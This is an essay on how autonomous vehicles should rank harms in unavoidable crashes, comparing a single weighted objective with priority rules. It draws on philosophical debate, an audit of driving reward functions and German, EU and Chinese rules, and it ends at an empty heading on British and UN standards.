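# Exception rules or a single objective: how autonomous vehicles should decide in moral dilemmas

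## What choice does an autonomous vehicle face when it cannot avoid all harm?

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that software can drive without a person steering, braking or watching the road. Its developers promise fewer crashes, since human drivers can be drunk, tired or distracted by a phone. Some collisions will still happen, and in some of them the vehicle will be able to choose between movements that carry different risks for different people. Somebody has to decide beforehand how the software ranks those movements. It can combine every harm and benefit into one score and choose the movement with the best score, or it can follow explicit rules that give certain things priority regardless of the score. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have argued about such choices since the early 2010s.

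Better engineering alone will not remove the problem. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes a vehicle waiting at a traffic signal, surrounded by queued cars, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Perfect sensors and instant reactions do not help, because the vehicle has nowhere to go. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, meaning that every path the vehicle could take leads to a collision. Software can check that the vehicle's path never leads into such a state, but only by assuming how drivers, pedestrians and animals will behave, and those assumptions are sometimes wrong. Handing control back to a person is not much of a remedy either, because human reactions are often too slow, as Nyholm (2018) points out in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*. The vehicle therefore acts on logic that a programmer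 wrote months or years earlier, so panic cannot excuse its decision as it might a human driver's.

### How the planner picks a movement

The planner is the part of the driving software that compares possible movements and chooses one. It starts with an estimate of the vehicle's surroundings, built from sensor data. From the vehicle's current position and speed, it generates a set of trajectories, each describing a possible path over the next few seconds and the speeds along it. It also predicts what other road users may do, often as several possibilities with a probability for each, since a cyclist near a junction may turn or ride straight on. It then scores every trajectory, selects the best and sends the first part of it to the steering and brakes. The cycle repeats a fraction of a second later with new data. In some designs, a neural network does part or all of this work.

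Goodall gives a simple form of the scoring step, which in slightly changed notation reads:

score(T) = Σ s(x) · P(x | T)

T is a trajectory and x is one of its possible outcomes. P(x | T) is the probability of that outcome if the vehicle takes T, and s(x) is a number for how bad the outcome would be. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm from that outcome. The planner adds up the expected harms for each trajectory and chooses the one with the lowest total.

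Goodall applies this to a bus that drifts into the vehicle's lane on a two-lane bridge. The vehicle can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves nobody else. It can hit the bus head-on, causing a moderate two-vehicle crash. Or it can try to squeeze past, which works if the bus driver corrects in time and otherwise ends in a severe crash for both. Finding the possible outcomes and their probabilities is the hardest technical part. The moral difficulty lies in s, which has to put death, injury and vehicle damage on a single scale.

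### The van and the pedestrian

In an invented case, a car comes round a bend and finds an empty van blocking its lane. If it brakes in lane, it hits the van, causing 30,000 euros of damage, and has a 0.1% chance of seriously injuring its passenger. If it swerves, it damages nothing but has a 1% chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian. To compare these harms on a single scale, the planner needs a price for a serious injury, and its choice depends on that price.

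| | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 30,000 euros | none |
| Chance of serious injury | 0.1% (passenger) | 1% (pedestrian) |
| Total at 2 million euros per injury | 32,000 euros | 20,000 euros |
| Total at 5 million euros per injury | 35,000 euros | 50,000 euros |

In the same situation on the road, the car swerves if an injury is priced at 2 million euros and brakes if it is priced at 5 million. The decision switches at about 3.3 million euros (30,000 divided by 0.009), where the extra 0.9% chance of injury from swerving costs as much as the 30,000 euros of damage to the van from braking.

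A planner of this sort follows an **aggregate objective**, a single weighted sum of all expected harms and benefits, so enough of one can outweigh any other. The alternative is an **exception rule**, an explicit rule that settles a conflict in favour of one consideration whatever the total. Suppose the designers require the car to take the trajectory with the lowest chance of serious injury and to consider property only if those chances are equal. Since 0.1% is less than 1%, the car brakes whatever monetary value is assigned to an injury, and it would still brake if the van held machinery worth ten million euros.

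The car's choice depends largely on what the rule puts first. A car that put its passenger's safety first would swerve, because swerving carries no risk for the passenger in this example. An injury-first rule means designers don't have to assign a value to an injury, but it relies on the same predictions as the total, so a bad estimate can still lead to the wrong choice. If the planner put the pedestrian's chance of injury at 0.05% instead of 1%, the rule would send the car around the van.

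The injury-first rule applies **strict priority**, an ordering in which a lower consideration counts only when options tie on every higher one. Philosophers also call this lexical or lexicographic priority, because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Computed probabilities hardly ever tie exactly, so the lower considerations rarely affect the decision. If the chance of injury were 0.100% for braking and 0.101% for swerving, the car would still brake and hit the van, at a cost of 30,000 euros, to avoid an additional 1-in-100,000 chance of injury.

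A **threshold rule** avoids this by giving priority only above or below a stated level of harm or probability. Designers might put injury first only when some option carries more than a 0.5% chance of serious injury. The pedestrian's 1% chance exceeds that, so the car brakes. If the threshold were 2%, the rule would not apply, and the car would decide by price again. The designers therefore have to justify where they set the threshold.

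A vehicle could also combine rules with a numerical measure of safety. Goodall proposes starting with widely accepted rules, under which property damage is preferable to injury, injury is preferable to death, and vulnerable road users get protection first. The safety measure would decide cases the rules do not settle, such as a choice between two similar injuries. Engineers have since built larger ranked sets of driving rules, called rulebooks.

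Two families of moral theory underlie the two methods. Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only by how good or bad their outcomes are; utilitarianism, its best-known form, measures outcomes by happiness and suffering. Deontology is the view that some acts are required or forbidden for reasons other than the total value of their outcomes. Goodall pairs maximising software with consequentialism and rule-following software with deontology. The pairing is a useful first guide but a loose one, because a utilitarian could recommend an exception rule if it led to better outcomes overall. Nyholm notes, for example, that a utilitarian might want cars that protect their own passengers in a crash, if people would otherwise refuse to ride in them and human drivers would go on causing deaths and injuries.

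### Are dilemmas of this kind relevant at all?

The van case is one of a family of thought experiments that began with the philosopher Philippa Foot. In her original, the driver of a runaway trolley can stay on course and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people accept steering but reject a surgeon killing one patient to save five others with the organs, although the numbers are the same. The trolley problem is to explain this difference. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defines a trolley case for vehicles by four conditions: there are two possible actions, the vehicle knows what each will bring about, each distributes benefits and burdens among at least two parties, and the parties' interests cannot all be satisfied. The van case is similar but does not fit this definition, because it involves probabilities.

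Several philosophers doubt that designers can learn much from such cases. According to Keeling, Johannes Himmelreich thinks they are rare, because a vehicle moving fast enough to be trapped will seldom have enough control to make a meaningful choice. Rebecca Davnall, in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, draws on vehicle dynamics to argue that the best response to all such cases is the car's best emergency stop. Nyholm agrees that braking is best in many scenarios, but not on a slippery road or with heavy traffic close behind. Even where Davnall is right, "always brake" is itself a rule, and she defends it on the grounds that it keeps risk lowest, a reason a consequentialist could accept.

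Keeling replies that trolley cases can isolate the properties that make an act right or wrong, however rarely such dilemmas occur. He compares them to the ideal gas law, from which physicists can learn a good deal about real gases even though no real gas consists of particles without size that collide with perfect elasticity. He imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The vehicle can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will slide into the pedestrians and kill them, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving the pedestrians. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the vehicle would have to accelerate. Keeling considers braking permissible, and concludes that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also matters.

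That is a real challenge to any score that counts only injuries and deaths. But the comparison with physics is generous, because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal one, while nobody has a comparable way to check how far a judgement about certain death carries over to a 1% risk of injury. Keeling himself speaks only of a "not unreasonable hope" that it does. Trolley cases therefore seem more useful for showing that a theory leaves something out than for deciding how much weight each factor should get.

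In a second line of criticism, Nyholm and Jilles Smids gave three reasons for caution in 2016, which Nyholm later summarised. Trolley cases include only a few morally relevant factors. They set aside moral and legal responsibility, which is central to any real crash. They also assume certainty, whereas people who program a car must assess risks in situations they cannot foresee. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, adds a point about fault from Frances Kamm and Antti Kauppinen. The people on the tracks are equally innocent, but in traffic one party has often created the danger by behaving recklessly, and it can seem fair for that party to bear more of the risk. In the van case, it might matter whether the pedestrian was standing on the pavement or had just run into the road.

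Keeling answers the complaint about missing factors by arguing that one morally relevant property does not lose its relevance because others exist. His answer on risk uses standard expected utility theory. The vehicle considers several ways the world might be, such as one in which the pedestrian steps out and one in which she does not, and assigns a degree of belief to each. Every action has an outcome in each possible world, and every outcome has a utility, a number for its moral value. The vehicle multiplies each utility by the corresponding degree of belief, adds up the products and takes the action with the highest sum. Keeling says that trolley cases help to work out what the utilities should reflect, and that this question is the same with or without risk.

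This is a good answer for a designer with an aggregate objective, who needs some source for the severity numbers. It is less useful to a designer who favours exception rules, because the formula already multiplies and adds. The rule "Do not kill a bystander" is clear enough when outcomes are certain, but when every movement carries some small chance of killing one, the designer must also decide how large a chance is too large. Nyholm and Smids have the stronger argument on this point, because a case with certain outcomes cannot settle that question.

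Another objection is that driving software does not work through dilemmas at all. Himmelreich observes that trolley cases suit software with explicit rules, while much of current artificial intelligence relies on neural networks that learn from data. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) describes a likely mathematical model for such vehicles, the partially observed Markov decision process. A system of this type always has incomplete information about its surroundings, so it assigns probabilities to their possible states, updates these with each observation, and selects the actions with the highest expected reward over a sequence of steps. There is no single moment of choice between saving five people and saving one. Engineers could train the system on trolley cases, but they would first have to specify the right answer, and philosophers do not agree on one.

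Some proposed algorithms take a described dilemma as input and return the permitted actions. One, by the philosopher Derek Leben, compares everyone's chances of survival and selects the action under which the worst-off party has the best chance. Keeling concedes that vehicles cannot deliberate in this way, because they lack reliable information about how many people a collision involves, let alone each person's odds. But he separates a decision procedure, which is a method of deliberating, from a criterion of rightness, which explains what makes an act right. Ethics can supply the criterion, and engineers can use it to design and test the software, whatever form the software takes.

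Even on Roff's account, people have to choose the objectives that the system learns to pursue. Where objectives conflict, as energy saving and passenger comfort may, the engineer must either rank them or decide how much of one to give up for another. Roff insists that this is no return to the trolley problem, and it need not be, but the engineer is still choosing between an exception rule and an aggregate objective.

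Himmelreich also holds that the question is political because people disagree about morality. In his view, society needs a compromise it can broadly accept, and a philosopher's verdict on a thought experiment will not provide one. Keeling agrees that broad acceptance is necessary but thinks it is not sufficient, since a society could agree on an immoral rule. Both can be right, because a fair procedure for choosing the rules still needs arguments about which rules are good.

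### The same choice in ordinary traffic

Himmelreich focuses on everyday driving instead of trolley cases. In The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, he recalls his surprise that engineers at Stanford spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk. Above walking pace, no car can be sure of stopping for a child who runs out at the last second, but a car that never exceeded walking pace would be too slow to be useful. Choosing a speed therefore means trading some safety for some mobility. Because the same software drives many cars, an engineer's choice works like a public policy.

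Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that autonomous vehicles distribute risk among road users even in regular traffic, explicitly or implicitly, and that a simple recipe such as hitting the brakes does not avoid the ethical questions this raises.

An autonomous vehicle faces this choice when it overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road. Moving further left makes the cyclist safer but puts the car's passengers and people in oncoming cars at greater risk. Waiting behind the cyclist takes up the passengers' time. The risk in a single pass is tiny, but it adds up across a fleet. If, to use invented figures again, a closer pass adds a one-in-ten-million chance of a serious injury and the fleet makes a hundred million such passes a year, the designers should expect ten more serious injuries a year. Under an aggregate objective, they would weigh those injuries against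 the time saved and let the planner calculate the gap. Under an exception rule, they would set a minimum gap and have the car wait whenever the road is too narrow for it, however long the queue behind.

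## What speaks for a single objective, and where does it go wrong?

The main argument for a single objective is that a fleet that always minimizes expected harm will do less harm over many trips than a fleet run on any other principle, provided its predictions and severity numbers are right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain emergency arises 10,000 times a year. Braking carries a 1% chance of killing one person, and swerving carries a 0.3% chance of killing two. Designers who wanted to avoid the worst outcome might write a rule that selects braking, since it never kills more than one person. About 100 people a year would then die. A planner that minimized expected deaths would swerve, and about 60 would die. Everyday road users can't know which of these crashes they might end up in, so they have good reason to want the car to swerve.

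In 2014 Goodall knew of no published research on how a highly automated vehicle should crash, and he called his own scoring formula primitive. But the formula already has what the argument for a single objective needs. It covers every outcome the planner has predicted, so a small chance of a terrible crash counts alongside a large chance of a scrape, and it can assign different severities to several grades of damage and injury. Goodall also wanted the planner to consider how reliable its estimates were, given the quality of its sensor data, though the formula has no separate term for this.

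A single objective gives every trajectory a number, so the planner always has an answer, whereas rules can conflict or fail to cover a case. Goodall illustrates this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Taken literally, it would stop a car from braking hard, because hard braking can cause whiplash. The car might not even leave the driveway, since traffic always carries some risk. Designers could keep adding clauses, but Goodall thinks they would never finish. In his bridge example, they would have to decide what the car should do if the oncoming bus is empty, has one passenger or three, or is carrying children. With a single objective, these differences only change the numbers assigned to each trajectory.

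Equal harms also count equally when they are added up. A broken leg adds the same amount whether the passenger or a pedestrian suffers it, unless somebody has written different weights into the code, where anyone who reads it can see them. Goodall worried that manufacturers, who have an incentive to protect their own customers first, could instead hide that preference in a neural network, where only long-term crash statistics would reveal it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, suggest going further and expressing every effect of driving in money, as the change in expected net profit across everyone affected. All the terms would then share a unit and could be added without separate weights. Governments already put a price on small risks of death, using the value of a statistical life.

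### Small gains for many people

If everything in a total can be traded against everything else, enough small benefits will outweigh a death. For example, suppose a fleet carries a million passengers a day, and a more aggressive driving style would save each of them two minutes. If the designers value an hour of a passenger's time at 15 euros, the saving is worth 500,000 euros a day. If they price a death at 10 million euros, the faster style scores better as long as it kills fewer than one extra person every 20 days, or about 18 a year. Those people would lose their lives so that passengers could each save two minutes a day.

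A consequentialist can reply that people make such trades all the time. *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences*, an essay by a former member of Google's self-driving car project, measures the risks in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. Driving in the United States carries about 0.013 micromorts per mile, yet people speed to get home a minute sooner, and pizza chains expose strangers to risk to save their customers from cooking. In the fleet example, one death every 20 days among a million passengers comes to 0.05 micromorts per passenger per day, roughly the risk of driving four miles. A driver who takes a route four miles longer because it is two minutes faster accepts about the same extra risk, and few people would call her reckless.

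The essay recounts a conversation in which a friend said that 100 deaths during the testing of driverless cars would be unacceptable even if the finished cars saved a million lives. It replies that testing means taking risks to save lives, which people generally accept, rather than killing to save lives, which they don't. It estimates that each day's delay in deploying safer cars adds about 1.5 billion micromorts worldwide, or 1,500 expected deaths. Prototypes, even if they drove very badly, would create about 100,000 micromorts over the whole of testing, or a tenth of an expected death. That second figure looks too low. Ten million test miles at the ordinary American fatality rate would create 130,000 micromorts, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Still, even if the estimate were a thousand times too low, the risk from testing would be smaller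 than the risk from one day's delay.

The reply works best when the people at risk also benefit, as passengers do. It is weaker when the extra deaths fall on pedestrians and cyclists, who save no time, and weakest when a single person bears most of the risk. Suppose a stranded car is holding up 200,000 people for two hours, and it could clear the road at once with a manoeuvre that has a 50% chance of killing the cyclist beside it. At the prices above, the time is worth 6 million euros and the risk costs 5 million, so the planner would go ahead. The reply does not fit this case, because the cyclist does not take similar risks every day for his own convenience.

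Raising the price of a death only moves the point at which this happens. At 100 million euros, the faster fleet could still kill one extra person every 200 days. As long as a minute has some value and a death has a finite price, some number of minutes will be worth more than a life. Only a rule can exclude that completely, for example by never letting saved time count against a serious risk of death. (Some philosophers defend limited aggregation, in which only harms of comparable seriousness may be added up against each other.) Without a threshold, though, such a rule would again keep the car from ever leaving the driveway. A consequentialist would say that trading time against small risks spread over many people is not a problem, and that seems right, but the cyclist's case does call for a rule.

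### The rider with the helmet

A planner that minimises expected deaths has to estimate who would survive a collision, and it will steer towards the people with the best chances. In Goodall's example, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If the helmeted rider has a 20% chance of dying and the other rider 40% (the figures are invented), the car hits the one with the helmet. Goodall expects many people to find this unfair, because the car targets those who paid for safety. For the same reason, it would hit the vehicle with the better safety rating. If the designers measured harm by insurance costs, it would also hit the cheaper of two cars.

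Goodall quotes the safety researcher Leonard Evans's statistics on pairs of drivers in the same collision. A woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. A car whose only objective was to minimize deaths would therefore aim for the man, the younger driver and the sober one, if it could tell them apart by their faces.

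One consequentialist answer is that the total should include the effect on helmet use. If wearing a helmet makes a rider a target, fewer people will wear one, and more riders will die in other crashes. But cars will face this choice so seldom that hardly anyone would stop wearing a helmet because of it, so the effect is probably too small to change the result. Targeting riders who wear helmets would also still be unfair if nobody's habits changed.

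The objection is to using information about helmets at all, so better weights do not help much. The weight on a death and the estimate of survival are already sound. Meeting the objection requires a rule that keeps certain facts out of the score. But if the car ignored helmets and in effect chose at random, it would cause 0.3 expected deaths per crash of this kind instead of 0.2, or one more death in every ten crashes.

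The rule also has to specify which differences between people may count. A car that must hit either a pedestrian or another car should usually hit the car, again because the people inside it are more likely to survive. Goodall's own proposal, which protects vulnerable road users first, depends on that kind of information. Designers might therefore let the planner distinguish a pedestrian from a car's occupants but ignore age, sex and protective gear. Within those limits, the planner could add up harms as before.

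### Weights that nobody checked

Adding up harms requires the right numbers, and Knox and colleagues found that researchers often had badly wrong ones. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and examined ten in detail. In reinforcement learning, software learns to drive by trial and error, usually in a simulator. A reward function awards or deducts points at each step, and the software learns whatever behaviour brings the highest expected total, so the reward function is an aggregate objective.

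For nine of the ten reward functions, they could compare a trip in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. It awards one point per metre, adds a little for gaining speed, takes off two points for leaving the lane completely, and deducts only 0.00002 points for maximum collision damage. A car that drives half a kilometre and is then wrecked scores 501 points, compared with zero for a parked car.

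Two functions passed this test, so Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better option. They looked for the share of safe arrivals, p, at which driving and parking score the same:

G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

G is the total number of points for a trip. In a function designed for crossing intersections, staying put until time runs out scores −1, a safe crossing scores 0.8, and a crash halfway scores −10.1. Solving the equation gives p = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.83. A car that crashed on about one crossing in six would score as well as one that never moved. Since each crossing is about 20 metres long, that is one collision every 0.11 km. For the strictest of the nine functions, the two scores were equal at one collision every 1.02 km.

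For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as those drivers and still count as acceptable.

One of the functions behind these results was for a racing game, and the calculations rest on assumptions about speed and distance, although Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same conclusions. A low collision penalty can be useful in training, because software that is still driving badly may otherwise learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could start with a low penalty and raise it to its proper level as the driving improves. But the eight teams that described their methods had all adjusted their functions by trial and error until the software drove acceptably, and had not derived the numbers from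 any view of how bad a collision is.

Better weights can fix this, but by the same arithmetic, the collision penalty in the intersection function would have to rise from 10 points to roughly 180,000 for the function to require even the drunk teenager's level of safety. Other faults need different terms in the function. Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded or penalised driving habits instead of outcomes. One of them penalised lane changes, which could make a car less likely to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. All ten functions that the audit examined closely also left out something that matters, such as fuel, the law or the passenger's experience, which in effect gives it a weight of zero.

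Later work suggests that the problem persists. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most of the functions it reviewed simply add up their terms, and that many of the rest use hand-tuned weights. The simplest safety term deducts the same amount for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. The only method the review found for checking reward functions was the one by Knox and colleagues, and nobody seems to have repeated its crash-rate test on newer functions.

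Some newer reward values would probably fail that test. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) awards 25 points for arriving and deducts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If only those two values counted and staying parked scored zero, a car that hit someone on three out of five trips would still score higher than a parked one. However, safe reinforcement learning usually limits risk separately from the reward, so the software may drive far better than this suggests.

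Some evidence also suggests that better terms in the objective help. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a fuller measure of risk cut the collision rate in dense simulated traffic from 61.9% to 38.8%. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still far too high for a real road. *SafeAlign-VLA* (2026) still uses a weighted sum of trajectory quality, risk avoidance and progress. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets the collision penalty high enough for collision avoidance to dominate every other goal, so the weight functions like a rule. An explicit rule against preferring a crash to a wait would catch the worst errors without anyone having to find the exact weights.

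### Is there one right objective?

Designers who look for better weights assume that a correct set exists. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that for some high-stakes decisions it does not. He relies on theorems from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Each theorem proves that no ranking of outcomes can satisfy all of a set of principles that each seem hard to deny.

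One theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius starts, roughly, with a population in which everyone is very happy. Making them all slightly happier and adding a large number of people whose lives are barely worth living does not seem to make things worse. If the added group is big enough, the resulting population seems no better than one of the same size in which everyone has the same welfare, slightly above that of the added people. Raising everyone's welfare in this equal population by a small amount is clearly an improvement. Together, these steps rank a huge population of lives barely worth living above the very happy population at the start. Most people would put the happy population first, so the ranking is circular.

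A single score cannot rank options in a circle, so it must violate at least one of the four judgements. Eckersley considers several solutions. Learning the score from human feedback does not help, because people's judgements contain the same conflict. Setting an exchange rate between the competing goals leads back to one of the unwelcome conclusions. Philosophers could give up one of the principles, but they disagree about which, and he thinks it would be irresponsible to build one side's answer into a machine.

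He therefore proposes that the objective itself should be uncertain. It could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or give a probability that one outcome is better than another. Some conflict remains even then, because any complete ranking must violate at least one of the four judgements. The chances of violating each one therefore add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. But a system with this kind of uncertainty will not violate the same principle every time.

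It is doubtful how much of this applies to cars. Eckersley says that real trolley cases will be extremely rare in driving, and his main examples are weapons, criminal justice and medical care. Arrhenius's theorem is about which people will exist, which a car's planner does not decide when it chooses between braking and swerving. Eckersley suspects that almost any set of competing goals will produce similar theorems, citing recent results about fairness in automated decisions. Minimising deaths and sharing risk fairly might conflict in this way on the road, but a proof about populations does not show that they do.

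If Eckersley is right, neither better weights nor strict priority will solve the problem. A complete list of priorities also puts every outcome in a single order, so the same theorems apply to it. An uncertain planner needs a rule for the cases it cannot decide. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and searching for a better option, and he admits that none is ideal. A car has a fraction of a second to act, and if it does nothing, it continues at speed. Goodall offers a more practical fallback, in which the vehicle should brake and evade when the rules conflict or the right action is uncertain.

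In the van case, suppose the designers give a 60% probability to the view that a serious injury should cost 5 million euros and 40% to the view that it should cost 2 million. They could average the two prices, weighted by probability, to get 3.8 million. That is above the switching point of 3.3 million, so the car would brake, and the designers would have a single objective again. This works because both prices are in euros. If the designers disagreed about whether an injury may be weighed against property damage at all, they would have no common unit to average. Eckersley's alternative is to act on the most likely view only if it leads by a set margin. If that margin were 30 percentage points, the 20-point lead here would be too small, and the car would brake by default.

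## Which priority rules already exist in law and official guidance?

Germany has gone furthest in writing priorities for unavoidable crashes into official texts. In 2016 its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), led by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car-industry executives. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017. The rules were not binding, but the German parliament turned some of them into law in 2021.

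### The German code of 2017

Some rules in the code rank one kind of harm above another, while others forbid the planner from using certain facts about people. In a few places, the code also lets designers count victims or compare totals.

| Subject | Content | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| People, animals and property (rule 7) | Accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person | Strict priority |
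| Age, sex, physical or mental constitution (rule 9) | Make no distinction between people on these grounds | Ban on using information |
| One victim against another (rule 9) | Do not offset victims | Ban on adding up |
| Number of injuries (rule 9) | General programming to reduce it may be justifiable | Permission to count |
| Uninvolved people (rule 9) | Those who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice them | Exception rule |
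| Licensing (rule 2) | Automated driving must promise less harm than human driving | Comparison of totals |

Rule 2 places the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations". Preventing harm is itself a utilitarian concern, so "other" in effect refers to benefits such as comfort or saved time. The rule also makes a licence depend on a positive balance of risks. A fleet that killed some people who would have survived with human drivers could still get a licence if it killed fewer people overall.

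Rule 7 comes closest to the injury-first rule in the van case, and it would also make the car brake. The Commission recognised the objection that damage to property can injure people later, for instance if a road tanker spills its oil or a city loses its power supply. A car that minimised all injuries would have to predict such consequences, which the Commission thought was beyond the technology of 2017. It adopted the simple priority anyway, because engineers could build it and it offered the greatest potential for reducing accidents in most cases. This consequentialist reason for a strict rule would weaken if planners could recognise a tanker and estimate the effects of hitting it. The rule also sets no threshold for the probability of injury.

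The Commission's commentary on animals puts preventing injury to people first. If the car can rule out such injury, protecting highly developed animals should always take priority over simple, calculable damage to property. A car that could hit either a dog or a parked van should therefore hit the van, provided nobody would get hurt.

The ban on personal features rules out using survival statistics on age and sex, but it does not clearly cover a motorcyclist's helmet, which is neither a physical nor a mental characteristic.

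### When may the car count victims?

Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims but may allow programming that reduces their number, which seems contradictory. The Commission explains that when designers write the software, nobody knows who will be in a future crash. A program that is designed to choose property damage over injury, injury over death and fewer victims over more can therefore be in everyone's interest, if it reduces the risk to every road user equally. The Commission compares it to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk of infection but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

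In the emergency itself, however, the Commission rejects sacrificing one person to save several. It follows the Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 judgment on the Aviation Security Act, which ruled out shooting down a hijacked aircraft with innocent people on board. The court held that this would treat them as mere instruments for saving others.

The difficulty is that designers decide beforehand what a car will do in an emergency. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car must hit either a person walking alone or a group of three, and that everyone it hits will die. If it chooses at random, each of the four has a 50% chance of dying. If it always spares the group, someone who is equally likely to be in any of the four positions has a 25% chance. But for someone who always walks alone, the chance rises from 50% to 100%. The program meets the Commission's condition only if people are in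 large and small groups about equally often, but motorcyclists, for example, usually travel in smaller groups than bus passengers.

The Commission could not agree about cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the car can only affect how many of them die. A car with failed brakes that must hit one of two groups already in its path might be such a case. The Commission thought it would be reasonable to require the course that kills the fewest people, but called for further study.

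The protection of uninvolved people is firmer, though rule 9 does not define involvement. A pedestrian on the pavement seems to count as uninvolved, but one crossing the road might not. Passengers have some protection too, because the Commission says that people have no duty to sacrifice their own lives. It also says that those who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not. In the Commission's example, a car on a hillside road can either drive over the cliff or risk killing children playing ahead. If the children count as uninvolved, the two principles support different choices.

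According to Rule 8, designers cannot program a car's response to a real dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another, in a way that is ethically beyond question. Under German law, a human driver who killed one person to save others would be acting unlawfully, but perhaps not culpably, and a court would judge the circumstances afterwards. The Commission doubts that anyone can turn such judgements into rules in advance, so it wants cars that avoid dilemmas and a public agency that collects the lessons from crashes. That seems sensible, but the planner must still select a trajectory when a dilemma occurs, and without a special rule it will use its ordinary scoring.

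Rule 6 deals with a conflict between safety and freedom. The Commission thinks there may be a duty to introduce automated driving if it would prevent harm, but it objects to forcing people to use it if this would reduce a person to a mere element in a network. In its view, greater safety alone cannot justify compulsory use, and no ethical rule always puts safety before freedom. Rule 7's priority for human life therefore applies to unavoidable danger on the road, not to every decision about transport policy.

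### Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act

The German federal government's 2021 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was intended to move driverless vehicles beyond trials and into regular operation. The resulting section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires vehicles that drive themselves within approved operating areas to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system may not weight those lives by personal characteristics.

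Rule 7 of the code puts preventing any personal injury before preventing property damage. Section 1e of the statute is less strict on this point. It ranks life highest but requires the system only to consider the importance of other interests. German lawyers would normally rank bodily health well above property, but the wording seems to leave some room for weighing a minor injury against very large property damage.

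Section 1e also omits the ban on offsetting victims against one another and the protection of uninvolved people. The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic, so the text does not expressly stop a planner from steering towards the smaller group. But the constitutional principle behind the Commission's ban still applies, and a court could interpret the section accordingly.

### The European Union and China

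In a 2020 report, an expert group advising the European Commission (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues) doubted that regulators could specify exactly what a vehicle should do in every unavoidable crash. The group suggested that the vehicle's behaviour could still be ethical if it resulted from how the vehicle continuously distributed risk, with the aims of improving road safety and treating categories of road users equally. The group also wanted the vehicles to cause no more physical harm to their users or other road users than conventional driving does.

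Under this approach, one policy covers both the gap a car leaves when overtaking a cyclist and its behaviour in an emergency. The car may have to give cyclists extra space because they are more vulnerable, so that they are as well protected as other road users. This resembles an aggregate objective with fairness requirements. It does not need a separate list of priorities for dilemmas, but designers still have to choose how to measure equality. Equalising risk per kilometre, for example, would favour different road users from equalising risk per hour.

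A binding 2022 EU regulation, which sets technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, contains some exception rules. According to Comenius Blog's *Top priority* (2024), it forbids discrimination by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It also forbids putting the protection of people inside the vehicle ahead of the protection of people outside it. That would rule out software that favours the manufacturer's customers, one of Goodall's concerns. The March 2026 version on EUR-Lex has updated definitions and provisions on automated parking.

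China's science ministry released ethical guidelines for research and development on driving automation in July 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*, 2025). They call for human-centred development, safety, fairness and transparency. They also give priority to human life, both inside and outside the vehicle (Li, *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*, 2025). Gong Ke, a member of the responsible ethics subcommittee, told Wang that the guidelines call for minimising harm to humans as far as possible in unavoidable accidents and extreme conditions (Wang, *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*, 2025).

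Read literally, this instruction would allow a car to hit one person instead of three, because that would usually cause less total harm to humans. The German Commission would object if the one person were not already in danger. Both texts put people before property, but they may differ on how to choose between people.

### General standards in Britain and at the United Nations

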